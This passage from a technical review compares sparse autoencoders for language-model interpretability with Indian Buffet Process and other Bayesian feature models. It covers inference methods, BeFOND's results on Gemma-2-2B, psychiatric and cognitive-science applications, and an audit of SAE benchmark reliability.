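A researcher who wants only one code per input, as an SAE provides, can search directly for the most probable code. *Scaling the Indian Buffet Process via Submodular Maximization* (Reed and Ghahramani, 2013) does this with a greedy algorithm. For each input, the algorithm starts with the best single feature and adds others as long as the score improves. It then removes any feature if that raises the score, and goes back to adding. At the end, it compares the result with the set of features it left out and keeps the better one.

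The score includes the fit to the data and the IBP prior. If all directions have non-negative entries, the score is *submodular*, which means that adding a feature improves it less when more features are already on. The greedy code is then guaranteed to get at least about a third of the way from the worst possible score to the best. In tests with up to 12 features, it got within 5% of the best score more than 99.9% of the time. The guarantee applies to one input with the dictionary fixed, so the dictionary can still be poor.

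The directions in an SAE have negative entries, and many pairs point partly away from each other. In the earlier superposition example, h = f₁ − f₂, h is 0 when both features are on. For that input, turning on f₁ raises the error from 0 to 1 if the code is empty, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if f₂ is already on. Because f₂ makes f₁ more useful, the score is not submodular and the guarantee fails. The greedy algorithm would still run, but its dictionary updates take NK²D operations, and the user again has to set a maximum K.

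*Spectral Methods for Nonparametric Models* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that learns the dictionary without searching for codes. The method averages products of two, three and four coordinates of the data, then solves for the directions and feature probabilities that would produce those averages. It has a guarantee on the dictionary's accuracy, and it matched variational inference in much less time. It finds the number of features by counting the large eigenvalues of a matrix based on the data's covariance. With 2,304 dimensions, that matrix has at most 2,304 eigenvalues, so the method cannot find the dictionaries SAEs are meant for, which have more features than dimensions.

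### Training an encoder

*Amortised inference* is the method closest to an SAE. In *Structured Variational Autoencoders for the Beta-Bernoulli Process*, Singh, Ling and Doshi-Velez use gradient descent to train a decoder together with an encoder network that predicts each feature's probability of being on. The loss is the expected reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes that depart from the IBP prior. An on–off choice has no gradient, so during training they replace it with a smooth approximation that takes values between 0 and 1. The whole dataset shares one set of stick fractions.

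The encoder replaces the sweeps with a single pass that computes the probabilities of all features for a new input at once. Without a sampler, slow mixing is not a problem. Training ends with a single set of weights, so labels cannot switch within a run, but they can still differ between runs, and gradient descent can still end in a poor optimum.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and characters, with a truncation level of 100 and α = 10. Sharing the stick fractions gave a better fit than an earlier method that treated all the variables as independent. On the digits, when both methods used the same smooth approximation, the estimated negative log-likelihood on test images fell from 96.4 to 86.5. But the model used about 18 features per image on average, instead of the 10 expected under the prior, even after they greatly increased the weight on the stick-fraction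 part of the penalty. They conclude that the prior did not regularise the model enough. A simpler model with a linear decoder did not learn sparse codes well either.

The IBP prior therefore had only a weak influence on the number of active features per input, which TopK fixes exactly. An encoder also has a fixed number of outputs, so the model has to be truncated to a finite number of features. The IBP is then reduced to a penalty on how often features are active, with lower expected frequencies for later features. Refining the encoder's estimate over a few rounds would restore some explaining away, but each round takes about as much compute as another encoder pass.

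### Removing the noise

Researchers have applied the IBP prior to larger problems, but without estimating the posterior. *Anchor & Transform* (Liang, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) used the prior to compress *embeddings*, the tables in which a neural network stores one vector for each word, film or user. Because a vocabulary can have millions of entries, the method represents every vector as a sparse, non-negative combination of a small set of shared vectors called anchors. In SAE terms, the anchors are the dictionary and each word's weights are its code.

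They put a two-parameter IBP prior on which word uses which anchor and let the noise go to zero, as in MAD-Bayes. Sampling and ordinary variational inference were impractical because both would have meant evaluating or training the network many times. With the two parameters scaled to match the noise, the limit is

prediction loss + λ₂ × (number of non-zero weights) + (λ₁ − λ₂) × (number of anchors)

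where λ₁ > λ₂ > 0. The one-parameter limit in MAD-Bayes had a penalty only for each feature, whereas this one also has a penalty for each activation and so favours a low L0. If λ₂ is 0.1 and the penalty per anchor is 5, an anchor that improves the loss by 0.3 for every word that uses it is worth adding once more than 25 words do.

Training starts with ten anchors and adds or removes some after each pass, depending on how the objective changes on held-out data. Liang and colleagues tested the approach on text classification, language modelling and film recommendation. It compressed the tables by up to 40 times and performed better than existing compression methods.

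The number of anchors is open-ended, as in the IBP, but the method keeps little else of the prior. Like MAD-Bayes, it drops the stick-breaking order and gives each word a single code, with no measure of uncertainty. The result is a sparse dictionary with a penalty on its size, which a researcher could have formulated without the IBP.

Inference would also be harder for activations than for words. A word recurs throughout the training data, so the algorithm can store its weights and improve them each time the word appears. Activation vectors almost never repeat exactly, so storing 40 weights for each of 500 million vectors would require 20 billion weights, and a new vector would have none. An encoder solves both problems, and adding one turns the method into an SAE with a variable number of features.

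### The price of nesting

Bussmann and colleagues report that training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE. The nested loss adds very little arithmetic, so most of the extra time probably comes from moving data and splitting one large matrix product into several smaller ones. A better implementation might reduce that time.

A nested dictionary needs no extra computation at inference, and using only a short prefix of its features can reduce computation. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, so a program can compute each feature without the others. Encoding an input takes about 4.7 million multiply-adds with the first 2,048 features and 151 million with all 65,536. Encoding it with 100 Gibbs sweeps through the full dictionary would take 15 billion.

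The saving over separate SAEs is smaller than one might expect. If training time is proportional to dictionary size, five SAEs that match the prefixes take

(2,048 + 6,144 + 14,336 + 30,720 + 65,536)/65,536 ≈ 1.81

times as long as the largest one alone. The Matryoshka SAE takes 1.5 times as long, a saving of about 17%. The stronger reason to use it is still that the five sizes share their features.

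In practice, variational, greedy and amortised methods all need a maximum number of features, and their compute grows with that maximum even if many features stay unused. Gibbs and slice samplers adjust the number of features as they run, but need many sweeps. These requirements reduce the larger saving that an open-ended prior seems to offer by determining the number of features in a single fit, without anyone having to try several.

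The prior also shifts the choice of dictionary size to the choice of noise level and α. In the earlier example of a parent and child, adding a feature for the child was worthwhile only if the noise variance was below about 0.115. Doubling the assumed noise can therefore remove features just as choosing a smaller dictionary would. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani fixed the noise level and α by hand in their experiments. A model can learn both from the data, but a linear model with Gaussian noise only approximates real activations. With enough data, it may keep adding features to compensate for the mismatch.

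Some researchers train SAEs of several sizes to find the best one, and inferring the number of features could make that unnecessary. Others want both a coarse and a detailed dictionary for the same activations. Even a perfect fit wouldn't provide both, because the posterior isn't nested. Each coarser dictionary would require running the full inference again with a lower truncation level or a higher noise variance.

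## What happens when probabilistic features are trained on language models?

Researchers have trained several probabilistic dictionaries on language-model activations, though apparently none with an IBP prior. Some keep the SAE's encoder and make the feature values random. BeFOND, the most similar to the IBP, drops the encoder and gives each on–off feature its own prior probability. The scores below come from published experiments, while the calculations about absorption and adding an IBP prior are derivations.

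### Random feature values

The simplest way to make an SAE probabilistic is to model it on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), whose encoder outputs a distribution over codes instead of a single code. Baker and Li (2025) tested this in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, using a one-layer language model and dictionaries of 2,048 features. For each feature, the encoder predicts the mean μ and variance s² of a Gaussian. The SAE samples a value from each Gaussian, keeps the 256 values largest in magnitude, and decodes them.

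The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the prior. Here the prior for every feature is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Baker and Li hoped that the noise would blur fine distinctions and push the dictionary towards general features. If so, a prior could have partly replaced a nested loss.

Public implementations of this model fix the variance at 1 and never draw a sample. The KL divergence is then

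½(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_n²)

which is an ordinary L2 penalty on the feature values. Baker and Li confirmed this by training the model alongside a TopK SAE with that penalty. Once they had matched five details of the two programs, such as the initial scale of the decoder, they found no significant difference across 13 runs of each. The explained variance differed by only 0.0003.

The Gaussian prior's sum-of-squares penalty favours duplicate features, but it does not favour general ones. One feature with value c has a sum of squares of c², while two features with the same direction and value c/2 each produce the same reconstruction with a sum of only c²/2. A factorised on–off prior discourages such duplicates.

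With sampling switched on and β at 0.0001, the explained variance fell to 0.329, from 0.900 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351. The prior therefore accounted for about 4% of the drop and the sampling for the rest.

The noise is harmful because it changes which features TopK selects. In an SAE trained without noise, the 256th and 257th largest values typically differ by about 0.0001, but the smallest noise the program allows has a standard deviation of 0.05. In a run that explained 47% of the variance, Baker and Li encoded the same tokens twice and compared the selected features. The number of features in both sets, divided by the number in either, averaged 0.109. The two sets therefore shared about 50 of their 256 features, compared with 32 for two random sets. About a quarter of the selected features had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only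 because of noise.

JumpReLU's learned thresholds failed differently. At the highest noise level, its L0 was 122 instead of the target of 256. Where the L0 stayed near the target, the selected features were much more stable, with an overlap of about 0.7, but the explained variance was still at most 0.785, compared with 0.921 without noise. These results all come from one layer of one small model, so larger models could behave differently.

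### A prior that allows exact zeros

A Gaussian variable is never exactly zero, so even an unneeded feature gets a noisy value that may be among the largest. Among other remedies, Baker and Li suggest a *spike-and-slab* prior, though they did not test one. Under this prior, a feature is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike), and otherwise its value comes from a broad distribution (the slab). Separate variables determine whether the feature is on and what its value is, so noise in the value cannot switch the feature on.

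An IBP model with varying feature values, (Z ⊗ V)A, already has this form.

Training such a model with an encoder is feasible. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the KL divergence has an exact formula when both the prior and the encoder's output are spike-and-slab distributions. If the encoder gives the feature probability r of being on, and the slab has mean 0 and variance 1, the formula is

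r ln(r/π) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − π)) + (r/2)(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The first two terms compare the probabilities of being on. The last term compares the values and disappears as r approaches zero, so a feature that is off has no penalty for its value. That paper applies the method to inverse problems (recovering an object from indirect measurements), not to language models.

Finding the single most probable code is harder. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives a similar prior, under which each feature has a positive probability of being exactly zero. The exact solution requires searching over combinations of active features, so the paper replaces the prior with a constant penalty per active feature, which it treats as a hard limit on their number. The result resembles TopK and loses the IBP's higher threshold for rare features.

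In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine the SAE and the VAE in another way. Their model, VAEase, keeps the random codes of a VAE but adds what they call "adaptive sparse estimation". They tested how well it estimates the number of dimensions a dataset really has and how well it finds very sparse codes for language-model activations. They report that its codes were sparser than those of SAEs and VAEs of equal capacity, and that its reconstruction was no worse. So random codes need not ruin reconstruction, although they did with TopK. But a lower L0 does not establish that the features are better, because absorption also lowers it.

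### How BeFOND finds a code

BeFOND, by Vafaii and colleagues, resembles the linear-Gaussian IBP model, but it has a fixed number of features and does not order them. Feature i has prior probability π_i, which training moves towards the feature's average activity. Unlike the IBP, BeFOND does not place a beta distribution on these probabilities.

For each input, BeFOND holds one probability r_i per feature and adjusts these probabilities to lower the *free energy*. This is the expected reconstruction error, scaled by the noise, plus β times the KL divergence from the prior. When β is 1, lowering the free energy brings the probabilities closer to the exact posterior. With β = 1 and noise variance σ², each update moves the log-odds of feature i, ln(r_i/(1 − r_i)), towards

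ln(π_i/(1 − π_i)) + (1/σ²) [d_i·x − ½‖d_i‖² − Σ_{j≠i} (d_i·d_j) r_j]

The first term is the prior. Inside the brackets, d_i·x measures how well the input matches the feature's direction, and the next term corrects for the direction's length. The sum subtracts what the other features already account for. If two directions overlap positively, a higher probability for one feature lowers the probability of the other, an effect called explaining away.

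In Vafaii and colleagues' version of the wet-lawn example, rain adds 2 to the reading on the lawn and 3 to the one on the roof, and the sprinkler adds 2 on the lawn only. Each has prior probability 0.1, and the noise has standard deviation 1.05. Suppose the readings are 2 and 3, exactly what rain alone would produce. Full steps of the update then give:

| Update | Rain | Sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
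| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Exact posterior | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The first update raises both probabilities because both causes fit the wet lawn. Rain then accounts for the water, so the second update almost rules out the sprinkler. The result is slightly too confident, because separate probabilities cannot represent how evidence for one cause makes the other less likely.

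### Why a single weighted sum is not enough

The same example shows why an encoder that uses one weighted sum per feature cannot match the exact posterior. The exact log-odds of the sprinkler are

a_s + ln((1 + e^(a_r − w))/(1 + e^(a_r)))

Here a_s is the log-odds that the sprinkler is on given no rain, a_r is the log-odds of rain given that the sprinkler is off, and w is the overlap of the sprinkler and rain directions divided by the noise variance.

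If the roof is very dry, a_r is very negative and the logarithm is close to zero. If the roof is very wet, rain is almost certain and the logarithm is close to −w. In both cases, a slightly wetter roof makes almost no difference to the sprinkler. A wetter roof counts against the sprinkler only between these extremes. The lawn reading matters however wet the roof is, because a_s depends on it.

A function of one weighted sum can become more or less sensitive overall, but the ratio between its responses to the roof and to the lawn never changes. Computing the exact posterior requires that ratio to change. The general proof by Vafaii and colleagues covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. It also covers BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs once they use a fixed threshold. TopK is an exception, because whether a feature fires also depends on the values of all the other features.

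They also searched numerically for the best encoder of this kind in the rain example. A roof reading of 1.5 is equally likely with and without rain. As the reading rises from 1.5 to 3, the exact probability of the sprinkler falls from 0.29 to 0.03. BeFOND's estimate falls from 0.23 to 0.02, but the best encoder's estimate falls only from 0.14 to 0.06.

The effect grows when many features share few dimensions. In one synthetic test, BeFOND learned 4,096 features in 256 dimensions. The average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.28 when features could not influence each other, and 0.69 when they could suppress each other.

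### Learning rare features

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature's direction changes only on inputs where the feature is active. If a feature is active on one input in 100,000, its direction is therefore corrected 10,000 times more slowly than that of a feature active on one input in 10.

Adam, which is used to train many SAEs, removes only part of this difference. Suppose 65,536 features have frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With plain gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 65,536 times as long to learn as the fastest. With Adam, the ratio is at least 256, according to a simplified analysis by Vafaii and colleagues.

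BeFOND uses the *natural gradient*, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution. For an isolated feature, this divides the update by the feature's expected frequency under the model, which cancels the disadvantage of being rare. Vafaii and colleagues prove that all errors in the dictionary then shrink at the same rate if the codes stay fixed and the model's expected frequencies and co-occurrences are correct.

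A factorised prior would get the co-occurrences of a parent and child wrong. If the parent is active on 20% of inputs and the child on 5%, the prior implies that both are active on 1% of inputs, but they occur together on 5%. BeFOND therefore does this calculation with its estimates for each input from the previous step, which can reflect such relationships. Vafaii and colleagues cite work by Picozzi that applies a similar correction to TopK SAEs, so the correction does not require a probabilistic model.

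### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and several alternatives on 50 million activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two tests measured the quality of the features. One-feature probing asks how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept from the single most useful feature, averaged over 113 tasks. RAVEL asks whether changing some features alters one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, while leaving its other attributes alone. With 524,288 features, the scores were:

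| Method | RAVEL | One-feature probing | Training time per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.827 | 0.789 | 989 s |
| BatchTopK | 0.748 | 0.773 | 70 s |
| Matryoshka | 0.743 | 0.774 | 77 s |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.685 | 0.751 | 78 s |

BeFOND's clear advantage is on RAVEL. Its lead over BatchTopK is only 0.015 in one-feature probing and 0.003 when the classifier can use five features. BeFOND's RAVEL score also improved more with dictionary size, rising from 0.786 to 0.827 between 16,384 and 524,288 features, while BatchTopK's rose from 0.729 to 0.748.

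The mean-field model in the last row of the table also has on–off features and approximates the posterior with separate probabilities, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. It did worse than the ordinary SAEs on both tests, and its probing score fell as the dictionary grew. An on–off prior alone is therefore not enough to explain BeFOND's results. The mean-field model may not have been at its best, because its training needed safeguards that limited large gradients and skipped some batches.

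The learning rule probably accounts for much of the gain. On synthetic data, Vafaii and colleagues replaced BeFOND's natural gradients with ordinary ones, either for the dictionary alone or for both the dictionary and the codes. Unmodified BeFOND recovered the true features better after 1,000 updates than either variant did after 100,000. They tuned each version separately, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the gradient.

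Differences in sparsity could also affect the comparison, because both scores tend to rise with L0. Among SAEs with 524,288 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier public collection, those with an L0 of 22 scored 0.614 on RAVEL and those with an L0 of 227 scored 0.756. Vafaii and colleagues chose the best L0 for each SAE from a few options, and the chosen values ranged from 200 to 800. They do not report how many features BeFOND activates per input on Gemma.

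The comparison with Gemma Scope also makes BeFOND look more efficient than it is. BeFOND matched the best probing score of the Gemma Scope SAEs after about 6 million tokens, whereas they had trained on 8 billion. But the BatchTopK SAE came within 0.001 of that score with 50 million tokens, so most of Gemma Scope's extra data evidently did little to improve probing.

Despite this advantage, BeFOND needs more computing time than an ordinary SAE to reach the same quality. At the measured speed, BeFOND takes about 1.6 hours to process 6 million tokens on eight H200 graphics processors, and almost 14 hours to process all 50 million. The BatchTopK SAE processes the 50 million in about an hour. BeFOND's higher RAVEL score may be worth the extra time.

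BeFOND needs more computation after training too. Each of the ten inference steps in the evaluation multiplies by the dictionary twice. With 65,536 features, the ten steps take about 3 billion multiply-adds per input, twenty times as many as an SAE encoder but a fifth as many as 100 Gibbs sweeps would take. Unlike a Gibbs sampler, BeFOND updates all features at once. Fewer steps may be enough for some purposes, because probing accuracy peaked within the first few, but RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps.

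### Does BeFOND absorb?

Vafaii and colleagues did not measure absorption. Explaining away is no protection in itself, and it can keep absorption in place. Suppose the child's direction has already become p + q, and the input is "Lily", also p + q. With the child on, the bracket in the parent's update is

p·x − ½‖p‖² − p·(p + q) = 1 − ½ − 1 = −½

so the parent stays off. The child has explained it away.

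Synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, whose true features include trees of parents and children, offer some indirect evidence about absorption. With 16,384 true features and as many learned ones, BeFOND detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.97. A Matryoshka SAE scored 0.55, or 0.83 after Vafaii and colleagues changed its training to prevent inactive features. A parent that missed a quarter of its inputs because of absorption would have an F1 of at most 0.86. Given BeFOND's average, at most about a fifth of all features can have scored that low, though that fifth could include many parents.

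The result is still better than one might expect from a prior that favors absorption, possibly because an on–off feature can't easily become absorbed during training. For this to happen gradually, the parent's probability of being on for "Lily" has to pass through one half, where uncertainty about whether the parent contributes adds 1/(8σ²) to the free energy. For a noise variance of 0.05, this is 3.6 bits per "Lily" input, more than the 2.2 bits that absorption eventually saves in the example with frequencies of 20% and 5%. The same barrier would make it hard for BeFOND to undo absorption that arose early in training.

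### Adding stick-breaking probabilities

We could turn BeFOND into a truncated IBP model by giving the probabilities π_i a stick-breaking prior. This would change only the prior term in each update, not the reconstruction error.

That change would be tiny for most features, because the IBP's posterior mean for a feature with many activations almost equals its measured frequency. Sorting a trained BeFOND dictionary by frequency would therefore give nearly the same order. The prior would matter mainly for features with few or no activations, whose probabilities it could lower further.

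BeFOND's algorithm weakens the prior even more. The belief after each step becomes the prior for the next step on the same input, whereas the update above assumes a fixed prior. The original prior therefore counts once, while the evidence counts again at every step. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ordinary conditioning on a single observation. Their largest model used ten steps and β = 1.5, so the evidence for an isolated feature counts about 6.7 times (10/1.5). A feature with prior probability 0.00001 then has to lower the squared error by 3.5σ² to be more likely on than off, compared with 23σ² under a fixed prior and β = 1.

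The order would also not make any prefix reconstruct the input alone, because BeFOND's error always involves the full dictionary. For that, we would have to replace it with a nested loss. If W_i is again the total weight of the prefixes that contain feature i, the bracket in the update becomes

W_i (d_i·x − ½‖d_i‖²) − Σ_{j≠i} W_max(i,j) (d_i·d_j) r_j

where max(i,j) is the later of the two positions. Later features now suppress earlier ones only weakly. Let the parent be in the first of five groups, with weight 5, and the absorbed child in the last, with weight 1. On "Lily", the parent's bracket is 5 × ½ − 1 = 1.5 instead of −½, so the evidence now favours turning the parent on.

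Changing the prior cannot turn the parent on for "Lily" without also turning it on for an input that contains neither feature. In the original update, the parent's bracket is −½ on both inputs, so any prior probability high enough to turn the parent on for one would turn it on for the other.

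## Are the features easier to interpret?

Researchers use at least three standards for calling a feature interpretable: people can describe what it responds to, it matches something that produced the data, or it reappears when they repeat the training. A feature can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a feature for "female names except Lily" is easy to describe and may appear in every run, but it doesn't match anything that produced the data.

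Nested training has a limited effect on whether the same features reappear, since the Ordered SAE was more consistent than the alternatives only among its early features. For the other two standards, Bayesian studies have compared small sets of features with expert knowledge and people's judgements, while studies of nested SAEs rely mostly on automatic scores. The results below come from published experiments, and the calculations of description length and uncertainty are derivations.

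### Features behind psychiatric disorders

Many psychiatric patients have several disorders at once, which suggests that some disorders share causes. In *Bayesian nonparametric comorbidity analysis of psychiatric disorders* (2014), Ruiz, Valera and colleagues used an IBP model to look for such causes in a survey that recorded which of 20 disorders each of 43,093 American adults had. Gaussian noise does not suit yes-or-no data, so in their model each active feature raises or lowers the log-odds of every disorder. A constant term sets the log-odds for people with no active features.

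The first test of the method used 200 artificial images, each a noisy combination of up to four base images. The Gibbs sampler used as many as eleven features early on. Within 50 iterations, four of them matched the base images, and the rest fitted noise and eventually disappeared.

In the survey data, the sampler found three features. The first raises the probability of all 20 disorders, especially personality disorders. The second mainly represents substance use and antisocial personality disorder, and the third represents mood and anxiety disorders. Psychiatrists already called these last two groups externalising and internalising disorders. Variational inference found the same three features, so the result does not depend on the algorithm. The features were also nearly independent, as the prior assumes.

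A more detailed analysis used the 52 criteria for diagnosing seven personality disorders. It produced ten features, six of which clearly correspond to one or two disorders. Two others mainly lower the probability of meeting the criteria for dependent personality disorder and matter mostly in combination with other features. Another resembles the feature for avoidant and dependent disorders but never appears alone.

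Ruiz and colleagues judged the tenth feature to be spurious. It is active for 1.43% of people, almost all of whom also have the feature for obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, and it cancels that feature's effect on the obsessive-compulsive criteria. Similarly, "not Lily" cancels part of another feature in the inverted dictionary.

The ten features were not independent. For example, 1.25% of people had both the feature that never appears alone and one of the features for paranoid disorder, almost five times the share expected if the two were independent. The data can therefore produce correlated features even under a factorised prior, which assumes independence, but this does not rule out absorption.

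The researchers also helped make the features readable. They reversed every feature that was active in more than 80% of people, so that "on" became "off". They started the variational algorithm from features found in six smaller analyses because a random start would not have given good results.

Experts can examine ten features and discard a bad one, but a large SAE has far too many to check this way. Reading 65,536 features at five minutes each would take about 5,500 hours.

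### Parts and wholes

Psychologists have asked whether an IBP model finds the same features as people. In *A rational model of the effects of distributional information on feature learning*, Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) used images that combined a common base with three of six parts, giving 20 possible images. Each participant received 16 cards. One group had four copies of each of four images, so the parts were strongly correlated. The other group had 16 different images, in which the parts varied almost independently. Every part appeared on half of the cards in both groups.

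The participants, 28 students, read that a Mars rover had found the images on a cave wall, and rated how likely the rover was to find various other images. Someone who sees the images as combinations of parts should expect new combinations, unlike someone who sees them as wholes. The group with independent parts rated new combinations as highly as familiar ones, but the group with correlated parts rated the new ones much lower.

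The IBP model made the same distinction. It learned the six parts from the independent set and the four whole images from the correlated set. Austerweil and Griffiths then compared its predictions with the average ratings of twelve test images, and repeated the experiment with different combinations of parts. These are the correlations between predictions and ratings:

| Model | First experiment, independent parts | First experiment, correlated parts | Second experiment, independent parts | Second experiment, correlated parts |
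|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Similarity to the cards seen | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The IBP has the best overall fit, but principal component analysis (PCA) does about as well in two of the four columns. PCA's features don't resemble the parts, since many of them contrast two parts that rarely occur together. A model can therefore predict people's ratings well even if people would not recognise its features. This matters for nested dictionaries because nested dropout with a linear decoder recovers exactly these PCA directions.

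Two further experiments found the same pattern with computer-generated objects and with lists of facts about imaginary animals, such as "lays eggs".

The agreement between the IBP and people may depend on the small number of cards. Under a factorised prior, six parts that each appear on half of the cards take 6 bits per card to encode. In the correlated set, four whole images that each appear on a quarter of the cards take only 3.2 bits. In the independent set, 16 whole images would take 5.4 bits, so the prior on the on–off pattern slightly favours wholes even there, because every card has exactly three parts and the parts are therefore not fully independent.

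The model still uses parts for the independent set because specifying six pictures takes far fewer bits than specifying 16. But, as with absorption, the bits for the pictures are counted only once, whereas describing the cards with wholes takes 0.6 fewer bits per card. With enough cards showing the same 16 combinations, the model would switch to wholes.

People's features also depend on more than the images themselves. *Constructing flexible feature representations using nonparametric Bayesian inference* (Austerweil, 2012) and *A nonparametric bayesian framework for constructing flexible feature representations* (2013) extend the model to features that can change position. In one experiment, some participants saw pairs of vertical bars that were always the same distance apart, while others saw pairs at varying distances. Only those who had seen varying distances accepted pairs at a new distance.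 The model predicted this, but it also predicted that these participants would readily accept a single bar, which they did not. They had apparently learned that every image contains two bars, whereas the model favours images with fewer features.

The order in which people see examples also affects which features they learn. Austerweil discusses an experiment by Schyns and Rodet in which people learned to recognise two shapes, separately and joined together. Those who saw the separate shapes first treated the joined version as a combination of two features, while those who saw the joined version first treated it as a single feature. The IBP cannot explain this difference if inference is exact, because it gives the same probability to the images in any order. Austerweil reproduced the effect with an approximate algorithm that processes images one at a time and never revises earlier codes.

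In another experiment by Pevtzow and Goldstone, people learned to sort the same four objects into categories in one of two ways. They became quicker to process the parts that distinguished their categories. People with different experience or tasks can therefore divide the same data into different features, so no prior is likely to find features that seem natural to everyone.

### Automatic scores for nested features

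Bussmann and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to assess 1,000 features from each SAE. The model wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activate it, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. Matryoshka features scored about as well as BatchTopK features and better than features from many other designs. But Peter and Søgaard found the features of ordinary SAEs easier to interpret.

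This kind of test hardly penalises absorption. Suppose a feature responds to every female name except "Lily" and is described as "female names". "Lily" is never the activating word in the texts that activate the feature, and it rarely appears in a random sample of other texts. The description therefore predicts almost every test text correctly, although it is wrong about "Lily".

Good descriptions may not require learned features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability and probing.

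Bussmann and colleagues also tested the SAEs on 35 classification tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. For each task, they chose the most relevant feature and trained a simple classifier on it. Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at every L0, and better than all six alternative designs at low L0s.

Two further tests measure whether removing features erases one concept and leaves others intact. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) begins with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the nurses are women. Researchers then remove the features that represent gender and check whether the classifier becomes better at recognising the profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the features for one class, such as a profession. The classifier for that class should become less accurate, while the classifiers for other classes should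 not. Matryoshka SAEs did much better than all the alternatives on both tests.

As a simpler measure, Bussmann and colleagues compared each feature's direction with the most similar other direction in the dictionary, then averaged these similarities. The average was considerably lower for Matryoshka SAEs. This suggests less composition, since a feature for "red triangle" would share part of its direction with other red or triangular features.

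As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, almost all of the Matryoshka SAEs' scores also stayed stable or improved, while those of other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find the features easier to understand, but recommend this for future work.

### A benchmark with known features

No one can check whether the features of a language-model SAE are the true ones. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, and the other 5,504 are not in any tree. Each tree has one feature at the top and three levels below it, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time. On average, 34 features are active per input.

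The data also make absorption fairly easy, because a child's value rises and falls with its parent's.

Feature frequencies resemble Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, but in the benchmark they fall more slowly, roughly as the inverse square root of rank. No version of the IBP produces this slower decline, because the frequencies of infinitely many features would then sum to an infinite L0. In the power-law version, frequencies fall faster than the inverse of rank. So the benchmark does not favour the IBP by matching its assumptions.

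*SynthSAEBench* recommends training SAEs with only 4,096 features, assuming that real SAEs also have fewer features than the language model. Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. The first is the average cosine similarity between learned directions and the true directions they are matched to. The second is the average F1 score when each learned feature is used as a detector for the true feature it most resembles.

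Matryoshka SAEs had the best results on both, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. They stayed ahead in most variations of the data, including trees of different depths. They did worse at low L0s, apparently because many features were permanently inactive.

Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose active features one at a time, had the best reconstructions but recovered the true features poorly. When *SynthSAEBench* packed the same features into fewer dimensions, their reconstructions improved further but their feature recovery got worse. The reconstructions relied on accidental overlaps between feature directions, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

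Even the best SAE scored well below linear classifiers trained with the correct labels, which reached an average F1 of 0.974. Part of the gap probably comes from hedging, since the SAEs have only a quarter as many features as the data. With 16,384 learned features, BeFOND came close to the classifiers.

### How reliable are the scores?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a May 2026 audit by David Chanin, examines six of the tests in *SAEBench*. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The spread shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

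| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| One-feature probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. These figures do not include variation between training runs, so a comparison of two training methods needs a larger margin.

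A more serious problem than noise is that both SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued when the tests removed 500 features. Taken at face value, this would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. When the tests removed only 10 features, SCR still fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs.

The audit then used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* to compare the scores with how well 35 SAEs had recovered the true directions. With 10 features removed, the usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with recovery. SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but this fell to −0.64 with 500 removed. Even at the usual setting, a perfect dictionary got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Probing scores tracked recovery better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent. The audit recommends against using SCR and TPP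 at all.

Most of the remaining tests can distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of prefixes, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best from each starting point. Researchers who choose prefix sizes or weights by small differences in benchmark scores may therefore be choosing at random.

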